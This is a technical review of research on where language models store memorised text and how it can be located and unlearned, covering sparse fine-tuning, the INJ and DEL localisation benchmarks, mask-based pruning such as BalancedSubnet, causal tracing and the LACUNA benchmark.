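This was not typical. On average, tokens near the end of the prefix mattered most, and changing a token disrupted memorised continuations less than the model's continuations of other paragraphs. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) helps to explain the smaller disruption. In Pythia 2.8B, the raw score of the most likely next token exceeded that of the second most likely by an average of 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on other text. A lead of 2.01 makes the first choice only about seven times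 as probable as the second, but a lead of 8.79 makes it about 6,500 times as probable, so a small disturbance rarely changes which token ranks first.

The exact-match score also exaggerates some of the disruption, because it stops counting at the first mistake. One memorised sign-up form continues with the words "three actions in your inbox every week". After a change to the prefix, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions" and then reproduced the rest of the form, but this continuation still scores zero.

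Memorisation also seems to be uneven across the text that the model produces. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, scored each token by how much more probable it is under the model than under a reference model that has seen the text less often:

$$\omega_t = \log\frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

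In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so its score is near zero, while the digits score high only if the model has learned that number. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the highest-scoring tenth of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive score. To check the measure, the researchers used pairs of models trained with and without certain texts. Scores from a 2.8-billion-parameter pair identified the tokens that a 6.9-billion-parameter model had gained from training on the text with an accuracy of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own confidence, used without a reference model, scored 0.48, so it did not separate memorised tokens from predictable ones.

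### Fine-tuning one weight in a thousand

Stoehr and colleagues then tested whether the weights with large gradients matter for recitation, by trying to unlearn paragraphs through those weights alone. They minimised

$$-\mathcal{L}(x^{M};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x^{N}),\, p_{\theta_0}(x^{N})\big)$$

The first term is gradient ascent on a memorised paragraph $x^{M}$. The second term measures how much the model's predictions on a batch of non-memorised paragraphs $x^{N}$ differ from those of the original model $\theta_0$, so minimising it keeps the two sets of predictions close.

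They computed the gradient of this objective for each weight, selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, and froze the others. In a model this size, that leaves at most about 125,000 weights to train. They took ten training steps, repeated the experiment for 50 memorised paragraphs, and compared the results with training all the weights and with training a random 0.1%.

Training only the high-gradient weights shortened the exact match on memorised paragraphs more than training all the weights did, and it changed the continuations of other paragraphs less. It still changed them, and the researchers stress how hard it is to remove one paragraph without affecting others. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not remove the memorised text.

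The random weights were bound to do badly. In its first step Adam, the training algorithm used here, moves every selected weight by about the same amount $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. For a small step, the loss therefore changes by roughly

$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|$$

where $S$ is the set of selected weights and $g_i$ their gradients. Choosing the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible, so those weights will beat a random selection over a few steps whether or not they have any special connection with memory. The comparison with training all the weights is more informative, because the sum over all weights is larger still, and yet the small selection did better. The remaining weights apparently added more side effects than forgetting, at least at the step size used.

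The choice of weights may also have taken less account of harm to other text than the objective suggests. Before training starts, the current model and the original are identical, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. If the researchers selected the weights at that point, using the formula as printed, the selection depended only on the memorised paragraph.

In a second experiment they tried to overwrite a paragraph instead of suppressing it. The replacement was the continuation the model had written when one token of the prefix was changed, and it usually made sense. They trained the model to lower the loss on this replacement and kept the second term of the objective the same. Training the top 0.1% of weights worked about as well as training all of them, but editing was harder than unlearning in both cases. This is partly because an edit succeeds only if every token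 of the replacement becomes the most probable one, while a single wrong token near the start is enough to end an exact match.

All these scores come from prompting the model with the original prefix. When Huang, Yang and Potts altered the prompts, they could still recover much of the text after sparse fine-tuning of the same model.

### Active, needed for recitation, or holding the text

"Localising memorisation" can mean showing that a component is active while the model reproduces a memorised text, that changing the component stops the model from reproducing it, or that the component stores the text. These claims need different evidence.

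The gradients and the attention pattern both support the claim that head 2 in layer 1 is active during recitation, though the head also attends to rare words in text the model has not memorised. When the researchers instead used activation patching, swapping internal values between a memorised paragraph and its altered version, other components appeared important.

Training the selected 0.1% of weights, which are spread across the model, stopped greedy decoding from reproducing the paragraphs. This does not show that changing head 2 alone would have had the same effect.

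The study does not show that the head or the selected weights store the text. If the head computes a signature for looking up a paragraph, damaging it would make the paragraph hard to retrieve but leave it stored in the model. Stoehr and colleagues say that memorisation is spread over many layers and components.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, propose much the same distinction for the same model. They searched for small sets of connections between components that control whether the model recites Wikipedia text. A set of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, controlled whether the model started reciting. Replacing the signals on these connections with signals from other text also made the model stop partway through, cutting its accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to about 13%. A smaller set of 14 connections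 could keep a recitation going but was poor at starting one.

Lasy and colleagues hypothesise that a compact trigger controls when the model recites memorised text, while the text itself is spread more widely through the model. Their evidence for the trigger is limited, because its connections had the expected effect when the researchers replaced signals with those from carefully matched examples, but not when they set the signals to zero or to an average. If the hypothesis is right, an unlearning method could disable the trigger and pass a prefix test while leaving the text in the weights.

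### Larger models and the course of training

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined whether the pattern in GPT-Neo also appears in Pythia models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and how it develops during training. They worked out how much one training update changes the loss on a given sequence:

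$$\text{change in loss} = -\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $u$ is the amount the update subtracts from the weights, and $\Phi$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged over the step. An update helps the model memorise the sequence if $u$ is large, the sequence's loss is sensitive to the weights, and $u$ and $\Phi$ point in the same direction. The calculation can be split by layer. Because Pythia's developers did not save everything needed to replay training, the researchers simulated updates at the saved checkpoints.

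Memorisation began within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training, when the one-billion-parameter model's loss on memorised sequences diverged from its loss on comparison sequences. By step 10,000, the model ranked more than 80% of the tokens it would later recite as the most likely next token. The lower layers contributed most, which matches the gradients in GPT-Neo. In those layers, updates from other training data also kept weakening the model's memory of text that occurs often in the Pile, which may be why the model needs to see such text repeatedly.

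This seems to conflict with work cited in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, in which memorisation rose sharply at the end of training and models gradually forgot earlier data unless they were trained on it again. The choice of text may explain the difference, because Eichin and colleagues followed sequences that the finished model could recite, so their memorised group excluded anything it had memorised early and then forgotten.

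They also set selected weights to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing about one weight in 50,000, excluding the input embeddings (the weights that first represent each token), stopped the model from reciting the test sequences exactly. The loss on comparison text rose by less than 0.1. Most of the selected weights were in attention layers, although the updates that taught the model these sequences had aligned most strongly in the feed-forward layers. The layers where damage stops a recitation may therefore differ from those where most of the learning happened.

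In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, zeroing head 0 in the first layer left only 5 of 32 frequently repeated sequences and 1 of 32 rare ones extractable. It also raised the loss on comparison text by about 0.25, or a 28% rise in perplexity, so the model uses the head for much more than recitation. Eichin and colleagues found no head with a comparable effect in models from 1.4 billion parameters upwards. They searched only three attention layers per model, so such a head may exist in another layer, but they think larger models spread the mechanism over several heads.

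Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. They replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how far the model strayed from a memorised passage. About 1.4% of heads in the largest OLMo 3 model, and none in Pythia 12B, were among the most important fifth for every kind of text tested. The importance of each layer followed a similar pattern within a family of models but differed between families, so the layers that matter most in one model may not be the ones that matter most in a model from another family. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on text the models had not memorised, so some of these heads may matter for generating any text.

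The parts of the model involved also depend on the kind of passage. Dentan and colleagues found that the lower layers of Pythia models were most involved when a model could guess a passage from its prefix, while passages that it truly recalled depended more on attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. They doubt that the head in GPT-Neo plays the same part in every form of memorisation.

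Experiments on larger models also show that stopping recitation reveals little about where the text is stored. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL. They chose heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text, without looking at memorised passages. The number of passages the model recited from a 32-token prefix fell from 5,540 to 473, while its perplexity on Wikipedia improved from 10.08 to 9.16. A different selection of heads, based on another benchmark, reduced the number to 1,133. Removing 729 random heads reduced it to 330 but raised perplexity to 146.82. If removing many different sets of heads can stop most recitation, success with one set is weak evidence that the text was stored in those heads.

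Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, got a similar result by editing feed-forward weights in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, well above the low layers that stood out in GPT-Neo. They split the weight matrices into directions and removed those that, on average over many texts, hardly affect the loss. They reasoned that general skills use the same directions for many texts, whereas each memorised passage relies on directions that few other texts use. Exact recitation of training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Exact recitation of famous quotations, which they had not used to design the edit, fell to 16.1%. The model kept nearly all its ability in logical reasoning but only about 66% to 74% of its score on arithmetic tests. In one school mathematics problem, it wrote out the same steps as before the edit but added 20,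 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

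## Scoring the methods that locate memorised text: the INJ and DEL benchmarks (2023)

Stoehr and colleagues picked out one attention head and a thousandth of GPT-Neo's weights, but they couldn't check whether these were the right ones, because nobody knows where a model stores a given paragraph. Every localisation method has this problem, since it returns a list of neurons whether or not they are correct. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built two tests of such lists. In INJ ("inject"), they train a new text into chosen neurons and check whether a method finds them. In DEL ("delete"), they switch off the neurons a method identifies and measure what the model forgets.

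Both tests cover only the neurons in feed-forward layers. Each neuron $i$ has an activation $h_i$, which depends on the input, and a list of outgoing weights $v_i$. The layer's output is the sum

$$o = \sum_i h_i\, v_i$$

Switching off a neuron means setting $h_i$ to zero, which removes one term. GPT2-XL, one of the models in the study, has 6,400 of these neurons in each of its 48 layers, or about 307,000 in total.

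### INJ: planting a sentence in known neurons

For INJ, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The four models they tested had all been trained on older data. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, chose 1% or 0.1% of its neurons at random, and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the average loss per token fell below 0.05. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.95 on average. All other weights were frozen, so anything the model learned about the sentence had to be in the chosen neurons.

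A localisation method then names $k$% of the neurons in each layer. If $\Gamma$ is the set of chosen neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ the set the method names, its score is

$$\text{Recall@}k\% = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

In GPT2-XL, 0.1% of the neurons is about 307, and a random selection of that size would on average include fewer than one of the 307 that the researchers trained. Recall does not penalise wrong answers, so the choice of $k$ matters. A method that names five times as many neurons as the researchers trained can score 100% even though four in five of its answers are wrong.

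The answer key may also contain errors. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing to the sentence, and they included the 0.1% setting to make this less likely. The key may also omit neurons that do contribute. To reproduce a sentence about a virus, the model still needs the neurons that handle grammar and medical vocabulary, but a method that identifies those neurons gets no credit.

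### DEL: switching off the neurons a method names

DEL uses text that models memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each of Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B. Each passage has a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix that the model reproduces almost exactly. OpenAI has not released GPT2-XL's training data, so Chang and colleagues searched by hand for passages that model had memorised. They found 105, including poems, speeches, licence terms and the signs of the zodiac in order. They set aside five passages per model for tuning.

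Let $A(y;\theta)$ be model $\theta$'s memorisation accuracy on the suffix of passage $y$, the share of tokens it ranks first. If $\hat\Gamma_x$ is the set of neurons a method names for passage $x$, and $X$ is the set of test passages, the two main scores are

$$\Delta_{\text{self}} = A(x;\theta\setminus\hat\Gamma_x) - A(x;\theta)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{neg}} = \frac{1}{|X|-1}\sum_{y \in X,\, y\neq x}\big[A(y;\theta\setminus\hat\Gamma_x) - A(y;\theta)\big]$$

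A good method makes the first score strongly negative and keeps the second near zero. Chang and colleagues also calculate both changes using edit distance in characters, since a single token can hold several digits of a number. They check general ability by measuring the rise in perplexity on 2,048 random sequences from the Pile. They never switch off neurons in the bottom layer, because that damages all memorised passages alike.

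The DEL benchmark sets neurons to zero instead of training the model further, because gradient training can make a model forget a passage even when it changes the wrong neurons. Zeroing the wrong neurons is much less likely to do this.

### Five ways to choose neurons

All five methods give every neuron a score for the passage in question and name the highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the suffix rises. This took 8.5 hours per passage on Pythia 6.9B, so the researchers left it out for that model.

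Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector and averages the result over the suffix. It takes a third of a second. The score measures how much a neuron adds to the layer's output, but not whether this helps predict the passage.

Integrated gradients scales a layer's activations up from zero to their real values in 20 steps. At each step it measures how strongly the probability of the correct token responds to each neuron, and adds up the results. Earlier researchers had used it to look for neurons that hold facts or private data. The method takes about 43 minutes per passage.

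Slimming comes from network pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts it can do without. It gives each neuron a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's activation. The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\ell(x; m) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the suffix. The second term pushes every mask value towards zero, so only neurons that help the model recite the passage should keep high values. This takes about 12 seconds.

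Hard Concrete, the other pruning method, corrects a mismatch in Slimming. Slimming leaves most mask values somewhere between 0 and 1, but in the test a neuron is either on or off. A neuron that was useful at 40% strength during training has no equivalent there. Hard Concrete therefore draws each mask value at random from a distribution that favours the two extremes:

$$\hat m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \log m_i\Big)\right), \qquad u_i \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

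Here $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and a small $\beta$ pushes the result towards 0 or 1. The method then stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1 and clips anything outside 0 to 1, so many mask values become exactly 0 or 1. The formula changes smoothly with $m_i$, so gradient training can adjust $m_i$, which it couldn't do with a real on-off switch. The penalty term is the expected number of neurons left on. After about a minute of training, the method selects the neurons with the highest $m_i$.

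Both pruning methods look for a small set of neurons that lets the model recite the passage with most others turned off. DEL instead tests whether the model can recite the passage without that set. The pruning methods also ignore other text, so a neuron that helps with every passage can score as high as one that helps only with this passage.

### What the methods found

The table shows INJ recall, as a percentage, when the researchers trained 0.1% of the neurons and each method named 0.1%.

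| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT2-XL 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When Hard Concrete selected 0.5% of the neurons, it found between 68% and 94% of those that held the sentence. Recall was lower when the researchers spread the sentence over 1% of the neurons. In that test on GPT2-XL, with each method selecting 1% of the neurons, Hard Concrete found 29.7% of the correct ones. Activations found 2.1%, only about twice as many as a random selection would.

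The table below shows the DEL results for Pythia 6.9B. The middle columns give the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons in each layer. The last column gives the rise in perplexity at 0.5%, from a starting value of 15.24.

| Method | Target passage, 0.1% | Target passage, 0.5% | Other passages, 0.1% | Other passages, 0.5% | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
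| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 57.7 | 3.8 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 48.7 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 32.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 26.8 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

All the methods do far better than chance. With Hard Concrete at 0.5%, accuracy on the target passage falls to about 42%. Jang and colleagues measured about 34% on unseen text with a smaller model. DEL does not measure accuracy on unseen text, so it is unclear how much of the 42% comes from memory and how much from ordinary prediction.

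Chang and colleagues say that integrated gradients is best at preserving other passages. This is partly because it deletes less of the target. On Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete at 0.1% of neurons lowered the target's score by 29.2 points and the other passages' scores by 3.8. Integrated gradients had a similar effect with five times as many neurons (32.3 and 4.9). On Pythia 2.8B, however, integrated gradients was more selective. At 0.5% of neurons, it lowered the target's score by 30.3 points and the others' by 2.1, compared with 29.0 and 3.7 for Hard Concrete at 0.1%.

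Zero-Out's results are surprising, since it directly measures the effect of removing each neuron. On GPT2-XL at 0.5%, it lowered target accuracy by 46.1 points, against 57.1 for Hard Concrete. The effect of removing one neuron is apparently a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. Redundancy may explain this, as with the hidden states that Huang, Yang and Potts swapped one at a time. The pruning methods can take redundancy into account because they adjust all the mask values at once.

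The methods normally switch off roughly 300 GPT2-XL neurons spread across 47 layers. The researchers also tried switching off the same number in a single layer. This reduced the model's recall of the target passage by less in every layer except one near the bottom, where it also badly damaged recall of the other passages. They conclude that the model stores a passage across many layers, with a few important neurons in each.

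### Neurons that several passages share

Switching off the neurons linked to one passage tended to damage recall of similar passages more than recall of others. When Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one postal address in GPT2-XL, the model also lost much of its accuracy on other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another, and one small set of neurons affected recall of both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The other localisation methods produced similar patterns.

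The methods may be too crude to separate neurons that belong to different passages, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them. Chang and colleagues don't settle which is right, though they found web pages that quote several famous poems and books, so the model may have learned some of these texts together. The agreement between methods slightly favours shared neurons. But none of the five is designed to avoid neurons that other passages need, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

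For someone who wants one passage deleted, the practical result is the same for now. A company that switched off the neurons for one customer's address would also damage the model's memory of other addresses, including some the model may need to give correctly. How much this matters depends on the text. Few people would object if deleting one spam e-mail also removed similar ones, and Chang and colleagues say it is debatable whether forgetting related passages should count as damage.

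### Does agreement between the benchmarks validate them?

Chang and colleagues report that INJ and DEL rank the methods consistently, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then Zero-Out and integrated gradients, and Activations last. They take this agreement as a sign that both benchmarks measure the same ability.

The only consistent result across the two benchmarks is that the two pruning methods lead. On both Pythia models, Activations beats integrated gradients in INJ but does worse in DEL. With five methods, even two unrelated tests would have the same top two one time in ten by chance.

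The two tests could also agree and both be wrong, because both look only at feed-forward neurons. INJ guarantees that the new text is stored in those neurons, but DEL only assumes this for text the model memorised by itself. Dentan and colleagues describe how other researchers reduced recitation by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers, while preserving the model's performance. A method could therefore do well on DEL and miss a large part of what produces the passage.

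INJ also cannot confirm DEL's most important result, because it plants only one sentence per copy of the model and so never tests whether a method can tell two planted sentences apart. The agreement between the benchmarks supports the claim that learned masks are better than neuron-by-neuron scores at finding a group of neurons that strongly affects a passage. It doesn't show that the passage is stored in those neurons. INJ's answer key also identifies only whole neurons, and *LACUNA* later examined localisation in individual weights.

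### A mask that spares other text

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 ways to reduce memorisation, including the five methods from INJ and DEL. Most of the comparison uses TinyMem, a set of models built for the paper, with 418,000 to 9.6 million parameters. Some are trained on number sequences and others on Wikipedia text.

The number sequences make memorisation easy to recognise. In one example, the training data contains 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14, with 11 in place of 12. A model that has learned the rule continues with 12, so one that writes 11 must have memorised the altered version. The researchers call such changes noise. They also planted backdoors, in which a trigger makes the model repeat a single token, although a backdoor is closer to a learned behaviour than to a memorised string.

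Three of the 17 methods work during training, and none of them reliably prevented memorisation without harming the model's performance. One of the three, from Maini and colleagues, reserves neurons for individual examples and had worked on photographs. In a four-layer arithmetic model it eliminated the memorised noise, but accuracy on clean sequences fell from 97.0% to 41.6%.

Fine-tuning the four-layer Wikipedia model on clean data removed all the noise and backdoors and improved perplexity. Sakarvadia and colleagues reject this method because it took about an hour, whereas BalancedSubnet, their preferred method, took 93 seconds for noise and 15 minutes for backdoors. An hour may be acceptable for a model this small, but fine-tuning takes longer on larger models.

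BalancedSubnet learns a mask over individual weights instead of neurons. It starts by giving each weight a random score and then repeats these steps:

1. In each layer, set the weights with the highest scores to zero.
2. Run the resulting model on a mixture of memorised passages and other text.
3. Adjust the scores, but not the weights themselves, to reduce the objective below.

$$w\,\mathcal{L}(\text{other text}) - (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{memorised passages})$$

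The first term penalises removing weights that other text depends on. Removing such a weight raises the loss on that text, so the weight's score falls until the mask leaves it in place. The second term favours removing weights that the memorised passages depend on. The number $w$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Choosing the highest scores is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through it as if the step were not there.

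Hard Concrete keeps the parts of the model needed to reproduce a passage, but its training does not directly limit the other harm caused by removing them. BalancedSubnet trains directly for both results that DEL measures, forgetting the passage and preserving other text, although it uses ordinary text for the second rather than other memorised passages.

Sakarvadia and colleagues used Chang and colleagues' passages for Pythia, but counted a passage as recited only if the model reproduced the 40 tokens after the prefix exactly. The table shows the percentage of passages recited and the perplexity on random Pile text. Subnet is BalancedSubnet without the penalty. Greedy, a method from Maini and colleagues, removes one weight at a time.

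| Method | 2.8B: recited | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: recited | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.5 | 21.98 | 89.3 | 19.46 |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7 | 31.75 | 13.7 | 26.98 |
| Slimming | 31.9 | 23.22 | 58.0 | 20.14 |
| Activations | 8.9 | 27.90 | 7.1 | 25.53 |
| Greedy | 4.4 | 32.35 | 1.4 | 34.57 |
| Subnet | 9.9 | 30.08 | 3.2 | 29.41 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1 | 23.02 | 6.5 | 22.73 |

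The penalty helps. On the larger model, BalancedSubnet left slightly more recitation than Subnet but raised perplexity much less. The increase was still substantial, at 17% on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. BalancedSubnet took about four minutes, compared with ten hours for Greedy.

The table also weakens the ranking from INJ and DEL. Activations came last in Chang and colleagues' ranking, but on Pythia 6.9B it removed more recitation than Hard Concrete and did less damage. The tasks differ, since Chang and colleagues deleted one passage at a time and Sakarvadia and colleagues tuned each method to reduce recitation of the whole collection. Even so, a developer who chose a method by its INJ score could have picked the wrong one for reducing recitation of a whole collection.

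Sakarvadia and colleagues' claim that BalancedSubnet removes memorised information "precisely" is doubtful. On the Pythia models, Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed roughly 2% to 10% of the weights, while the other weight-based methods removed less than 0.01%. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, even 2% is 138 million, or about 300,000 for each of the roughly 450 passages the model could reproduce. Many of those weights may have nothing to do with the passages and may be ones the model does not need.

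### BalancedSubnet on newer models

Merullo and colleagues later ran BalancedSubnet on OLMo 2 for comparison with their own weight edit. Removing only 0.15% of the seven-billion-parameter model's weights cut exact recitation of training passages from 99.9% to 6.0%, close to the Pythia result, and raised perplexity from 19.04 to 23.59. On historical quotations, which the mask did not target, 60.0% remained. Results for the one-billion-parameter model were similar, at 3.0% for training passages and 57.0% for quotations.

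Merullo and colleagues want to suppress all recitation, so they treat the surviving quotations as a shortcoming of BalancedSubnet. Their own edit left far fewer. For someone who wants to delete only particular passages, the problem is instead that the model lost about 40% of the quotations, which were not targets of the edit. The quotations required only eight correct tokens, so they were easier to complete than the longer training passages, and the collateral loss on long texts could be higher.

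BalancedSubnet remained more effective than older methods when Merullo and colleagues shifted the start and end of the prompt, as Huang, Yang and Potts had done. But the edited model produced mostly nonsense in place of memorised text, and sometimes in place of ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to the part of the objective that raises the loss on memorised passages, as gradient ascent does.

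## Whether deletion works better in the right weights: from Hase and colleagues to LACUNA

INJ and DEL measure how well a method finds the neurons behind a memorised passage. Anyone who deletes a passage by changing only those neurons also assumes that the best place to remove it is where the model stores it. Researchers tested this assumption first on facts and later on unlearning, and the results seem to contradict each other.

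### Causal tracing

ROME and MEMIT, the editing methods that Patil, Hase and Bansal used to delete facts, change feed-forward weights in the early to middle layers. Their developers chose these layers with causal tracing, which damages a prompt and then checks which internal values repair the answer:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of" and note the probability of "Seattle". In one example it is 0.923.
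2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but at one token and layer restore the values from the clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those values carried information about the fact.

The size of the recovery is

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

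If restoring one part of the model brings "Seattle" back to 0.5, the effect there is about 0.54.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the tracing effect predicts where an edit will work. They used GPT-J and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the feed-forward values of five neighbouring layers at a time and kept the largest effect at any token, which gave one number per layer. Then they used ROME to install a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tested edits at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured how much each edit raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

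At layer 6, ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well in the early layers even for facts that tracing located in layers 16 to 20.

The first of these percentages is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. The follow-up experiments are stronger evidence. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five tasks, one of which was to erase a fact by making the true answer improbable. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing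 never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing itself.

Their explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also point out that tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, not where to change the weights.

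The result may mean either that knowing where information is stored doesn't help much in choosing which weights to edit, or that causal tracing doesn't reliably find where it is stored. To tell which, researchers need a model in which they already know where the information is.

### Unlearning in the weights that hold the answers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, built such a model. (This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who compared 20 scores by patching.) They first tested three existing localisation methods, including Activations from Chang and colleagues' study. Each method picked 10% of the feed-forward neurons, and NPO then changed only those neurons' outgoing weights. On both models tested, choosing a random 10% balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods.

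The methods might simply have picked the wrong neurons, so the researchers removed that possibility in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on TOFU's retain set only. This is the retrained reference model.
2. Choose 10% of the neurons at random and train the forget set into their outgoing weights, with everything else frozen.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by changing only those weights and once by changing an equally large random selection of other neurons.

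To compare the two runs fairly, they blended each unlearned model with the original in 5% steps and used extraction strength to plot forgetting against retention. The area under the curve is larger when a model can forget more of the target text while losing less of the rest. The table shows averages over five random seeds. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know".

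| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: storage weights | Llama 3.1 8B: other weights | OLMo 2 7B: storage weights | OLMo 2 7B: other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the right weights made no visible difference. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the result was the same on a second measure, which compared the models at 95% of their original usefulness. With five seeds, a small advantage is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

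Lee and colleagues then considered whether the training signal was the problem. None of the four methods gives the storage weights a clear value to return to. WGA, NPO and DPO compute their loss from the model's output, and RMU pushes the hidden states of one layer towards a random direction. So they trained each feed-forward layer of the Llama model to match the reference model's output at that layer. Changing the wrong neurons brought the layers about as close to the reference as changing the right ones.

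The experiment has limits that matter for later work. The researchers used no retain data for unlearning, which they regard as unrealistic to require. They judged success by what the models produced and how closely the models' layer outputs matched, but didn't test whether further training would bring the deleted answers back.

### Personal details in known weights

*LACUNA*, published in July 2026, includes that last test. Its researchers divided 1,200 invented people from an existing synthetic dataset into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap. Three groups were for forgetting and three for retaining, so a tester can see whether an unlearning method changes the weights assigned to the first three and leaves those assigned to the others unchanged.

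They then continued training a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The data contained 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens of articles, posts and reviews about the invented people, and two billion tokens of questions and answers about them. When a text concerned someone in a group, they set the gradients of all weights outside that group's 5% to zero. Ordinary text could update every weight. No group's 5% included the embeddings, the normalisation layers or the last two blocks of layers. The researchers later used those last two blocks to teach the models to answer questions.

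General benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. The researchers built tests for e-mail addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Each test had 100 people to forget and 100 to retain, all chosen from those whose details the models had learned.

Here the researchers chose the weights before the model had read about anyone, so the answer key doesn't depend on any localisation method. Without such a model, a tester could treat one localisation method's answer as the truth and score unlearning methods against it, but this would only show whether two methods agree, and both could be wrong. INJ was a forerunner of this design, but it didn't mix ordinary text into the training.

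The unlearning is easier than a real request would be, because in every test the details to forget and the details to retain are of different types, such as e-mail addresses and birth cities. A method can do well by suppressing e-mail addresses in general, whereas a company asked to delete one customer's address has to keep everyone else's. In preliminary runs, some methods did badly when both sets contained the same type of detail.

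### The precision score

Localisation precision measures whether an unlearning method changed the storage weights more than the rest. Give each weight a score $s$, such as the size of its change. Then pick one storage weight $i$ and one other weight $j$ at random:

$$\text{precision} = \Pr(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_i = s_j)$$

Suppose two storage weights changed by 0.9 and 0.2, and three others by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Pairing each storage weight with each of the others gives six pairs. The storage weight changed more in five of them, so precision is about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that the method treated both kinds of weight alike. The researchers also tried scores based on whether unlearning reversed the change from learning the details, and reported each method's most favourable score.

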